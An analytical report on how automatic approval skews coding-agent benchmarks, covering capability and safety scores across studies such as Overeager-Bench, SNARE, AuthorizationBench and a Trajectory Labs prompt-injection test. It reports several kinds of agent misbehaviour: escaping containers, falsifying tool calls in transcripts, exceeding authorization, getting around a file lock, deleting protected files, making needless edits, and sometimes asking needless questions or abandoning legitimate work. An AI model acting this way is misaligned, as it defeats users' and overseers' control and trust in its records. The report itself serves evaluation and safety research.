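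Each run should start on a fresh machine, which the harness deletes after saving the results. Ordinary containers may be too weak to hold models that are good at hacking. Some of OpenAI's agents escaped from their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. AISI, which used virtual machines to separate agents from its other systems, saw no attempt to break out.

Logs should go to a system that the agent can't change. METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were all small tests, but they mean that a transcript alone isn't a fully reliable record. Investigators can compare the transcript with a separate log of network traffic.

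Every run also needs limits on time, tool calls and model costs, which a pilot can help set. If nearly all successful pilot runs finish within two hours, a four-hour limit will cut off few successful runs and will stop an agent from spending days on an impossible task. The developers should also cap the total cost and the number of agents running at once. These limits do little to prevent a single fast mistake, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

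Someone has to be able to notice problems during the runs. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and 28, but staff didn't discover them until general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of July 28. They then terminated all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

Searching transcripts afterwards is slower and easily misses things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a January incident, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits in six days at OpenAI.

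In a closed environment, even a blocked attempt to reach an outside address should trigger an alert, because an ordinary bug fix rarely needs to make one. The alert should go to someone on duty with the authority to stop the benchmark. That person needs a single command that halts every run and cuts the network but keeps the disks for investigators. The command has to work from outside the agents' environment, and the team should test it before the benchmark starts.

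Developers should also check that each task can be solved within the rules, tell the agent which systems it may touch, and give it a way to report a fault or give up. Stating the limits can help. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. But even with clear instructions, the network should be closed. In Anthropic's simulated version of a broken task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

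## What automatic approval does to a capability score

A capability score is meant to measure how much work an agent can do. When a program approves every action, the score measures what the agent achieves without human help, which is the right thing to measure for some purposes. The conditions are also the same for every model and practical to repeat thousands of times.

But the score doesn't reflect how much a user would have helped the agent or how much the agent would have burdened the user. A good question doesn't help the agent because nobody answers it properly, and no refusal prompts the agent to look for a better approach. Interruptions don't lower the score, so an agent that asks ten needless questions per task can score the same as one that asks none.

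The score also doesn't measure how sure the agent was. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asked to make sure. Maintainers of the code would want to know which happened, since the next guess may be wrong.

### What a "yes" can settle

In DelegationBench's simulated tasks, 227 runs by eight models ended with a question to the user. To measure the effect of automatic approval, Pochampally had a program answer every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." and let the run continue. Pochampally had sorted the questions by type before looking at the outcomes.

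| What the agent asked | Runs that went on to act |
|---|---|
| Simple permission | 97.5% (117 of 120) |
| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
| A choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| Timing | 33.3% |

*Source: Pochampally.*

A "yes" answers "May I delete this file?" but doesn't identify which file to delete. If two files fit the description, the agent has a 50% chance of guessing correctly both before and after the reply. Of the 45 runs in which the agent didn't act, 20 ended with it requesting information, 14 with it asking again, 2 with it refusing, and 9 in other ways.

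An agent may also take "yes" as approval of whichever file it mentioned first. That is worse for a benchmark than a repeated question, because the log then records approval of a choice that nobody made. The percentages in the table therefore show how often the agent went ahead, not how often it succeeded. DelegationBench also builds each scenario around a single proposed action, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong than a real project does.

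The reply also worked better for some models than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in all 10 of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 acted in 26 of 39 and requested information in 8 of the other 13. The samples are small, but they suggest that a fixed "yes" can penalize a model for the kind of question it asks.

Automatically answering "yes" would probably resolve an even smaller share of agents' questions in real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why Claude Code stops during interactive work. It stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get missing credentials or access in 12%. Only 11% of the stops were for approval or confirmation. Claude classified the stops itself, so these shares are approximate, but 11%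 is far below the share in DelegationBench, where over half of the questions were requests for simple permission.

### What a refusal would have added

A harness that approves every action doesn't show how an agent responds to a refusal. Pochampally tested this separately, using short tasks with a written policy. When the model asked for approval, the program sometimes refused and sometimes approved a modified action, such as moving a report to the Trash instead of permanently deleting it.

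No model took the denied action in any of the 268 runs that ended in a refusal. In the message-sending tasks, four of the five model families carried out the changed version in every run, and the fifth did so in 13 of 15. A brief correction, which automatic approval never provides, was usually enough in these simple tasks.

Users also correct agents without being asked. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. More experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many people who switch off approval are evidently still watching. A benchmark run in bypass mode omits the corrections these users make, even though it uses the same approval setting.

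A pass rate also doesn't measure how users feel about the interaction. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 33 people with programming experience worked through bug fixes with different agents. GPT-5 resolved 85% of the problems and a smaller model trained to ask useful questions resolved 71%, but participants rated the two almost equally overall, at 3.79 and 3.75. Some complained that the smaller model asked too many questions or generic ones, which an automated run wouldn't record either.

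### One agent, three scores

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A works without asking on 80 of them and solves 56. On the other 20 it stops to ask, for permission on 10 and for a missing fact on 10. Agent B never asks and solves 62.

If the benchmark counts a question as a failure, A scores 56. If the benchmark replies "yes" to every question, A scores 65, because it also solves 7 of the 10 tasks where it needed only permission and, by guessing correctly, 2 of the 10 where it needed a fact. If the benchmark gives real answers, A solves 7 of the 10 tasks in each group and scores 70.

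| How the benchmark treats a question | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 56 | 62 | B |
| Replies "yes" | 65 | 62 | A |
| Gives a real answer | 70 | 62 | A |

Agent A is the same model in every row. The benchmark's developers decide which agent wins when they write the code that handles questions.

Of B's 62 passes, 8 involved out-of-scope actions. Without them, B drops to 54 and scores below A even when every question counts as a failure, assuming that A stayed within scope. Such actions are fairly common in tests designed to find them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first, according to Pochampally.

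If a developer tried to avoid the problem by dropping the 20 tasks on which A asked and reporting 56 out of 80, or 70%, an agent could raise its score by asking about every task it found difficult.

If the user takes 15 seconds to answer a permission request and two minutes to answer a factual question, giving real answers to all 20 takes 22.5 minutes. In return, A solves 14 more tasks than it would if its questions ended the run, which works out to about 1.6 minutes of the user's time per extra task. Most developers would accept that, but they might not if A asked the same questions on all 100 tasks.

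Counting questions as failures lowers a score by the share of tasks on which the agent asks, multiplied by the share of those tasks it would have solved with an answer. For A, that is 20% × 70%, or 14 points. At the asking rates in UnderspecBench, and with the same 70% success after an answer, the score would fall by about 1 point for the agent that asks least often and about 31 for the one that asks most often. The effect would be smaller on benchmarks with clearer instructions.

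A real comparison would also need more than 100 tasks. Each score here has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, so a lead of 65 to 62 could easily be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The spread in A's own score is more reliable, because the 80 runs without a question are identical in all three rows.

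### Which claim the score supports

Which of A's three scores is valid depends on what the score is for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the measurement theorist Michael Kane's idea that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a test rather than to the test itself. Researchers should therefore first state the conclusion and the conditions under which it would follow from the scores. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly advises authors to state the intended interpretation, how they ran the test and what decision it should inform before they treat a score difference as a difference in capability.

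Suppose a company wants an agent to work through bug reports overnight, with nobody on call. The agent's questions would go unanswered, as they do in the fully automated benchmark, so full automation is the valid test and 56 is the right score for Agent A. Having a helpful person answer questions during the test would inflate the score. The score of 65 would be right only if the company's pipeline also replied "yes" to everything, which would be an odd setup.

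If the agent will work with a developer who answers its questions, 70 is the best estimate, and the company would choose the wrong agent if it relied on the automated score of 56. If the company only wants to know whether the model can write the code once it has all the facts, the benchmark should supply them at the start so the agent doesn't need to ask.

Many benchmarks already come close to that last case. When human engineers prepared SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, they removed tasks with unclear descriptions. An agent has little reason to ask about the tasks that remain, so automatic approval probably distorts the scores only slightly. But the scores then support claims only about clearly described work.

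At the opposite extreme, Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench by removing or obscuring essential information and keeping only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Nearly every agent would score close to zero in a fully automated run. Those scores would be accurate for unattended use, but they wouldn't help anyone choose an agent to use with a person present.

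### When the right change is no change

Even an automated test of unattended work is valid only if its tasks resemble what unattended agents encounter, including out-of-date bug reports. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an estimate that up to 49% of bug reports can be duplicates. In May they released FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the correct fix is already in place. The agent should leave the code alone, although it may add tests or edit comments and documentation.

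The five models, each running in a coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex, made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions had a large effect on the two models that the researchers studied in more detail:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
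| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

*Source: Gloaguen and colleagues.*

Failure to notice the existing fix explains only part of this. In 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, Sonnet recognized that the bug was already fixed. But it left the code alone far more often when the instruction presented doing nothing as acceptable. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency to edit anyway an action bias.

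FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure, so an "undesirable" edit isn't always harmful. Of the runs in which Sonnet edited the code unnecessarily, about 47% included at least one edit that had no effect on the program's behavior, but 87% included changes to code unrelated to the reported bug.

An ordinary bug-fixing benchmark can't detect action bias because every task needs a change. Sonnet solved 70.0% to 72.5% of the tasks with real bugs whichever instruction it received, so a company choosing instructions by that score would have no reason to prefer the one that prevents needless edits.

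The result also suggests a problem with fixed replies. If an agent finds that a bug is gone and asks what to do next, a program that always answers "go ahead" might push it toward an unnecessary edit, much as the instruction to edit did with GPT-5.4 mini. FixedBench tested neither this effect nor whether a user would have refused the edits.

The instruction that worked best, to change nothing if the bug was gone, also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. The researchers gave agents 150 tasks in which an earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work. With only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Adding the instruction raised those figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. Telling an agent that it may stop is therefore a poor substitute for having someone who can tell it whether the work is finished.

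### Twenty requests with and without a check

Benchmarks also tend to score each task separately, while an unattended agent may build each piece of work on the last. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested agents on this kind of cumulative work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, released in November, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, with the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

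The ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when they did them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the hidden tests, even if the agent had broken something and repaired it later. Only 39% of the chains had no failure at any point.

The fall from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that early mistakes cause later ones, because some of it would occur even if failures were independent. If each request had a separate 95% chance of success, only 36% of 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95²⁰). A direct comparison is better evidence. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they attempted the same requests on the developers' code than on code with an unnoticed mistake.

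Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with an outside check. After a failed request, the agent received a message saying that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The results for five of the ten models show how uneven the gains were:

| | Chains completed, no check | Chains completed, with check | Broke a passing test, no check | Broke a passing test, with check |
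|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

*Source: Cuadron and Gupta. One attempt per chain.*

GPT-6 Astra beat GLM-5.3 when nobody checked the work but lost by almost 15 points when someone did, so the reversal in the two-agent example can also happen with real models. The table probably overstates GLM-5.3's improvement, because GLM-5.3 averaged 51.2% over eight unchecked attempts rather than 46.4%. But GPT-6 Astra averaged 53.2% over eight attempts, so the order still reverses.

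The check also made all ten models more likely to break tests that had been passing. The share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the repair attempts sometimes damaged working code.

This is only an analogy for a refused action, because the check came after the agent had finished a request, not before it acted, and the hidden tests were far more reliable than a person glancing at a prompt. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes when told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% when told only that verification had failed. In an approval step, a refusal that gives a specific reason is therefore probably much more useful than a bare "no".

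The other result is that the check lost most of its benefit when it wrongly rejected half of the correct submissions. On a set of 100 chains, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44 without a check, 60 with a perfect one, 58 when the check also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 47 when it rejected half of them.

A second model couldn't easily have taken over the checking. When the ten models judged finished code without access to the hidden tests, they were right only 53% of the time.

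### Whether the scoring trains agents not to ask

Companies often improve coding agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewarded behavior becomes more likely. If the reward is assigned by the same rule as an automated benchmark's score, the model may learn to stop asking for confirmation.

For example, guessing solves 2 of Agent A's ten tasks with a missing fact. Asking solves 7 if someone answers, so training would favor asking. But if a question ends the run as a failure, asking solves none and training would favor guessing. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and it applies to real models only if their developers train them under a similar rule.

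Benchmarks commonly give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave even minimal credit for it.

The clearest evidence that such a reward changes behavior comes from mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four small models on solvable problems, where "I don't know" never earned a reward. This training could cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

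They also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" was the right response. On one test set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the time, compared with 8% after the standard training. Its accuracy on a set of ordinary school problems was 85% instead of 90%. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave a single answer, so the result may not carry over to large coding agents, which can look for missing facts themselves.

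Sun and colleagues studied a task closer to the coding case, with mixed results. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that needed changing, with a simulated user available to answer questions. They report that rewarding task success alone gradually made the model worse at interacting with users. In their final scores, however, the score for following users' preferences, such as how they wanted to be asked, fell from 69.1 to 57.4, while the score for asking well without burdening the user fell only from 43.7 to 42.5.

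When training left out only the reward for good questions, the model asked more questions over time, and more of them were hard for the user to answer. This is the opposite of learning not to ask, but it fits the same logic, because in this setup the model got answers to its questions and no penalty for asking them.

Training can also improve the questions models ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, and both its questions and its pass rate improved. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Developers can therefore counteract any pressure the benchmarks create.

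Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias "likely stems from" reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. That is plausible, but they didn't train any models to check it. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would mean training two copies of the same coding model on the same tasks, with one copy's questions counted as failures and the other's given real answers. Researchers could then compare how often each copy asks questions when a person is present.

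## What automatic approval does to a safety score

A safety score usually counts how often an agent does something it shouldn't, such as deleting a file nobody asked it to delete. In bypass mode nothing stops such an action, so the score measures the model's restraint inside a given harness. Under review, the approver can block the action, so the score measures the model and the approver together.

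Suppose one agent attempts an out-of-scope action in 20% of runs, and its reviewer catches 90% of them. A second agent attempts one in only 4% of runs, but its reviewer catches half. Both agents get the same score with review, because 2% of runs end with an out-of-scope action in each case. If both were instead reviewed by people who catch 13.6% of bad actions, the rate for Anthropic's testers, about 17% of the first agent's runs and 3.5% of the second's would end with an out-of-scope action.

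A bypass score can't replace a reviewed one either. Multiplying the 20% by a reviewer's published miss rate gives only a rough estimate, because reviewers miss some kinds of action more often than others and models propose different actions. Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In the SABER tests, auto mode reduced safe completions as well as harmful outcomes.

### Prompt injection with and without review

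Anthropic published one of the few tests that give both scores for the same models. It commissioned the test from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, and reported the results in its August announcement of auto mode as the default. The test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that would have harmed a real user, such as sending out private data.

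| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average (bypass mode) | 0% (auto mode) |

*Source: Anthropic. The bypass average is for its "latest models".*

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks out of 720 without review and 42 with it, a reduction of 69%. Some of that reduction may come from sandboxing rather than the reviewer, because Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox limits.

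The Claude result mostly reflects the models rather than auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models as the auto mode figure, it amounts to 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Even without a reviewer, the Claude models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, so the second column alone doesn't show that auto mode is a much better reviewer than Auto-review. To compare the reviewers, Trajectory Labs would have had to give both the same harmful actions to judge.

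Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, attacks could plausibly work in as many as 4% of all such scenarios.

Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the models in the results. I'm unsure whether tuning on that model helps or hurts the Claude models in the comparison. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on another company's model, but Anthropic may also have trained the successors to resist attacks that worked on Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort.

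The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, which lack the safeguards in each company's browser extension. It also used the product versions available on July 17. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

### Out-of-scope actions in four harnesses

Unlike prompt injection tests, Overeager-Bench, which Qu and colleagues released in May 2026, tests what agents do when nobody is attacking them. Its 500 scenarios are ordinary requests, such as the cleanup task with the old credentials file, and the agent can complete each one without exceeding its scope. The researchers tested 15 combinations of harness and model in about 7,500 runs, using four harnesses with up to five models each.

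Each scenario has a list of "traps", which are out-of-scope actions that a program can detect in the logs or in the files after the run. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap, whether or not the agent completed the task. The researchers tested each scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and aggressive behavior, and kept it only if the aggressive script set off traps that the cautious one avoided.

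The table covers the three models that they ran in all four harnesses.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

*Source: Qu and colleagues. The model columns show the share of runs with an out-of-scope action.*

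Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. A company that read only the OpenHands score would think the model was very careful. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, so its lower out-of-scope rate didn't mean less finished work.

The 27.7% was probably calculated from fewer than the 500 runs reported for it. According to the detailed results, 8.8% of these runs set off a trap of the most serious kind. That would be 44 of 500 runs, but the same row lists only 14 such hits. Both percentages fit a total of 159 runs almost exactly, with 44 overeager runs and 14 serious hits. If the total was 159, the margin of error puts the overeager rate between about 21% and 35%, still far above 1.1%.

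The scoring program is also too strict. It flagged 25 runs in a sample of 50, but when two people relabelled the sample, their labels supported only 19 of those flags. All six false alarms came from scenarios about race conditions, in which a file can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

### Whether asking explains the difference

Qu and colleagues credit the result to OpenHands asking before it continues. This explanation is plausible because Ji, Zhang and colleagues found in UnderspecBench that the harness affects how often a model asks. But the four harnesses also differ in their system prompts, tools and time limits, and the experiment didn't vary the approval step on its own.

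Confirmation was switched off, so OpenHands could not have stopped an action with a permission prompt. Any question must have come from the model itself, in the middle of the task. Qu and colleagues don't report how often the model asked in each harness or what reply it received.

The reply may well have been automatic. OpenHands' *Headless mode* documentation for version 0.59, the release they tested, lists `--no-auto-continue` as the option for interactive use, which implies that unattended runs continue by default. According to OpenHands' current documentation, headless runs approve every action and users can't change this. If an agent asked about the credentials file and the harness sent a reply to carry on, the agent itself was responsible for holding back afterwards.

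Time limits don't explain the gap. OpenHands had 600 seconds per run and the other harnesses had 300, but extra time gives an agent more opportunity to go out of scope. The researchers left out the OpenHands runs that timed out, 12 with GLM-4.6 and 15 with MiniMax-M2.7. Even if all of them had included an out-of-scope action, OpenHands' rates would rise only to 6.8% and 3.2%, well below Claude Code's. The extra time and the exclusions may have raised OpenHands' completion rate, though, so its lead of a few points on that measure is weak evidence of better performance.

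The breakdown by category fits the explanation poorly. The researchers use cleanup tasks as their example of when an agent should ask. With GLM-4.6, OpenHands went out of scope in 10 of 25 cleanup runs, and Claude Code in 2 of 25. In one OpenHands run, the agent did not ask before deleting a folder that contained a file marked "do not delete".

A second benchmark from largely the same team is harder still to reconcile with it. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran the same four harnesses with five models, 10,000 runs in all, and the order reversed:

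| | Sonnet 4.6 in Overeager-Bench | Sonnet 4.6 in SNARE | Average of all five models in SNARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% | 36.2% |

*Source: Qu and colleagues; Qu, Liu and colleagues.*

If OpenHands stayed within scope in the first benchmark because it tends to ask, asking should have helped it in the second one too. But SNARE measures overeagerness differently. It counts a run as overeager if the agent sets off a trap or if it adds or deletes any file without being asked, even one the user wouldn't have minded. OpenHands may just leave more files behind. SNARE also adds pressure to its scenarios, such as a claim that a demo starts in five minutes, and spends part of its budget on whatever has already made an agent misbehave. Its rates are therefore higher than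 ordinary use would produce. All four harnesses had the same 600 seconds.

I wouldn't rank the harnesses based on either benchmark, because neither included a fair test of whether asking for confirmation explains the difference in scores. Such a test would use one harness and one model, keep the prompt, tools and time limit fixed, and switch only the confirmation step on and off. The researchers would also need to log every question the agent asked and decide in advance how to answer it.

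### Telling the agent what it may touch

Overeager-Bench includes a cleaner experiment on the wording of the request. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to, and ran both in Claude Code.

| Model | Out of scope, no statement | Out of scope, with statement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.1% | 3.9% |
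| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 3.9% |

*Source: Qu and colleagues.*

The two versions arguably measure different abilities. The agent only has to follow a written limit when the prompt includes the statement, but otherwise has to work out the limit from the request and the files, as it would for most users. A safety benchmark that spells out the scope in every prompt could therefore report almost no out-of-scope actions for an agent that often oversteps in normal use.

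The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied four other features, GLM-4.6's out-of-scope rate was 14.4% when the prompt gave no limit and 11.8% when it gave an explicit one. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. How the researchers generated the 76 scenarios also affected the results. In a second set, MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 6.6% of runs without the statement, compared with 21.1% in the first.

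Other evidence suggests that written limits help, though not with every model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that received complete limits stayed within them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from recordings of real Claude Code sessions and had a model play the user from a chosen point onward. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had locked. An explicit ban in `CLAUDE.md` stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from getting around the lock, but Kimi K3 still got around it.

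A safety report should say whether the prompt, the system prompt or a standing instruction file stated limits on the agent's actions. Two laboratories could use the same model, harness and approval setting and still get very different rates of unsafe actions if only one told the agent to "delete nothing except temporary files".

### Agents that asked first

Unlike these benchmarks, AuthorizationBench (from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*) gives the agent a real answer when it asks. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, and 32 of them concern software development. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. The agent could contact a simulated user who approved actions within scope, refused those outside it and never mentioned the limits unprompted.

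Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before completing the task, and 21.6% otherwise. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of exceeding authorization were still about 40% lower when agents consulted the user.

This is an association, as the researchers acknowledge. Whatever makes a model ask in a given run may also make it careful, in which case forcing it to ask would achieve less than the association suggests. The simulated user was also an ideal approver, because it had a list of the forbidden actions and was told to refuse them all. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action individually let 40% of out-of-scope actions through.

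The timing of the questions suggests that asking could help more than the averages imply. Of the 313 runs in which an agent asked a question and exceeded its authorization, 214 contained no question until after the first unauthorized action, when the user could no longer prevent it. Counting those 214 with the runs without questions would leave 99 violations in 2,034 runs, or 4.9%, among agents that asked in time. That figure overstates the benefit of asking, however, because an agent that exceeds its authorization on its first action has no chance to ask beforehand.

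Agents exceeded their authorization in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands, one of the three harnesses, compared with 19.6% in Anthropic's agent kit and 19.7% in OpenAI's. All three had the same business tools, time limit and simulated user, which may be why the differences were much smaller than in Overeager-Bench.

Two other results show that a narrower safety test can miss violations. In pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents exceeded their authorization in 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure, such as a compliant route that took more steps. An agent that resists prompt injection, as in the Trajectory Labs test, may therefore still exceed its authorization on an ordinary request. 36.6% of the violations occurred in tasks where the unauthorized action caused no direct harm, so a benchmark that counted only damage would have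 scored them as safe.

### Changes to the setup that have nothing to do with approval

Approval is only one possible reason for two safety scores to differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is code that organizes a model's work, much as a harness does. These scaffolds were simple versions written for the study, not coding products. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether a model refuses the right requests. The main analysis includes 60,112 scored answers.

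Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. In one, a second copy of the model criticized each answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy could then revise it once. This was the study's closest equivalent to an automated reviewer, but the critic could only advise, and it judged answers instead of actions.

The third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate workers, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points. The test format seems to explain much of this drop. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered an open question instead. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open form changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points.

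The average also hides large differences between models. On the flattery benchmark, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Scoring can matter as much as the setup. Gringras used a model to judge whether answers were refusals, and found that a simpler keyword-matching program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The contrast between Overeager-Bench and SNARE may have a similar cause, since they use different rules for what counts as overeager.

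Gringras concludes that safety needs testing in each configuration. The study didn't vary approval settings, so it doesn't measure the size of their effect. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model's safety score from one harness will hold in another, even if both run in bypass mode.

### Scoring a run that stops to ask

In a safety test without a user, a run that ends with a question is hard to score. The agent has done no harm so far, but it hasn't finished, and nobody knows what it would have done if someone had answered.

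Two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 tasks. The cautious one completes 50 within scope, goes out of scope on 10 and stops to ask on 40. The bolder one completes 75 within scope, goes out of scope on 15 and stops to ask on 10.

| How the benchmark treats a pause | What it reports | Cautious agent | Bolder agent | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | Share of all runs out of scope | 10% | 15% | Cautious |
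| Leaves it out | Share of remaining runs out of scope | 16.7% (10 of 60) | 16.7% (15 of 90) | Neither |
| As a failure | Share of all runs completed within scope | 50% | 75% | Bolder |

Counting pauses as safe is reasonable for measuring how much damage an unattended agent will do, because an agent that has stopped does none. But an agent that asked about everything and did no work would get a perfect score. Counting pauses as failures suits a company that needs finished work overnight, but it gives an agent that asks a sensible question about the only copy of some credentials the same score as one that gives up. Leaving pauses out makes the score depend on which tasks each agent found doubtful, so the two agents are no longer scored on the same tasks.

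The best general solution is to report pauses as a separate outcome. Readers can then count them in whichever way fits their situation and see how much the choice matters. If every paused run would have gone out of scope after the user answered, the cautious agent's out-of-scope rate would be 50% instead of 10%, and the bolder agent's would be 25% instead of 15%. So the data aren't enough to tell which agent is safer with a user present.

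Scoring the actions before the ending avoids an easy mistake. A program or judge can go through each run in this order:

1. If the agent took an out-of-scope action at any point, the run counts as out of scope, even if the agent asked about it afterwards. In AuthorizationBench, that applies to the 214 runs in which the questions came too late.
2. If it stayed within scope and finished the task, the run counts as a safe completion.
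3. If it stayed within scope and ended by asking the user something, the run counts as a pause.
4. Any other unfinished run counts as a failure without overreach, with timeouts listed separately.

AuthorizationBench already separates completion from authorization, which prevents another misreading. These are its results for Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands:

| | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
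|---|---|---|
| Completed within authorization | 74.8% | 49.0% |
| Completed, but exceeded authorization | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| Not completed, within authorization | 5.2% | 34.3% |
| Not completed, and exceeded authorization | 2.4% | 4.9% |

*Source: Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization.*

The violation rate was lower at high effort, 16.8% against 19.9%, but partly because the model finished far fewer tasks. In 43% of high-effort runs, it used up its limit of 35 steps, often because it kept exploring. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, found both kinds of failure in current models. Some ran into access limits on their first step, and others abandoned legitimate work.

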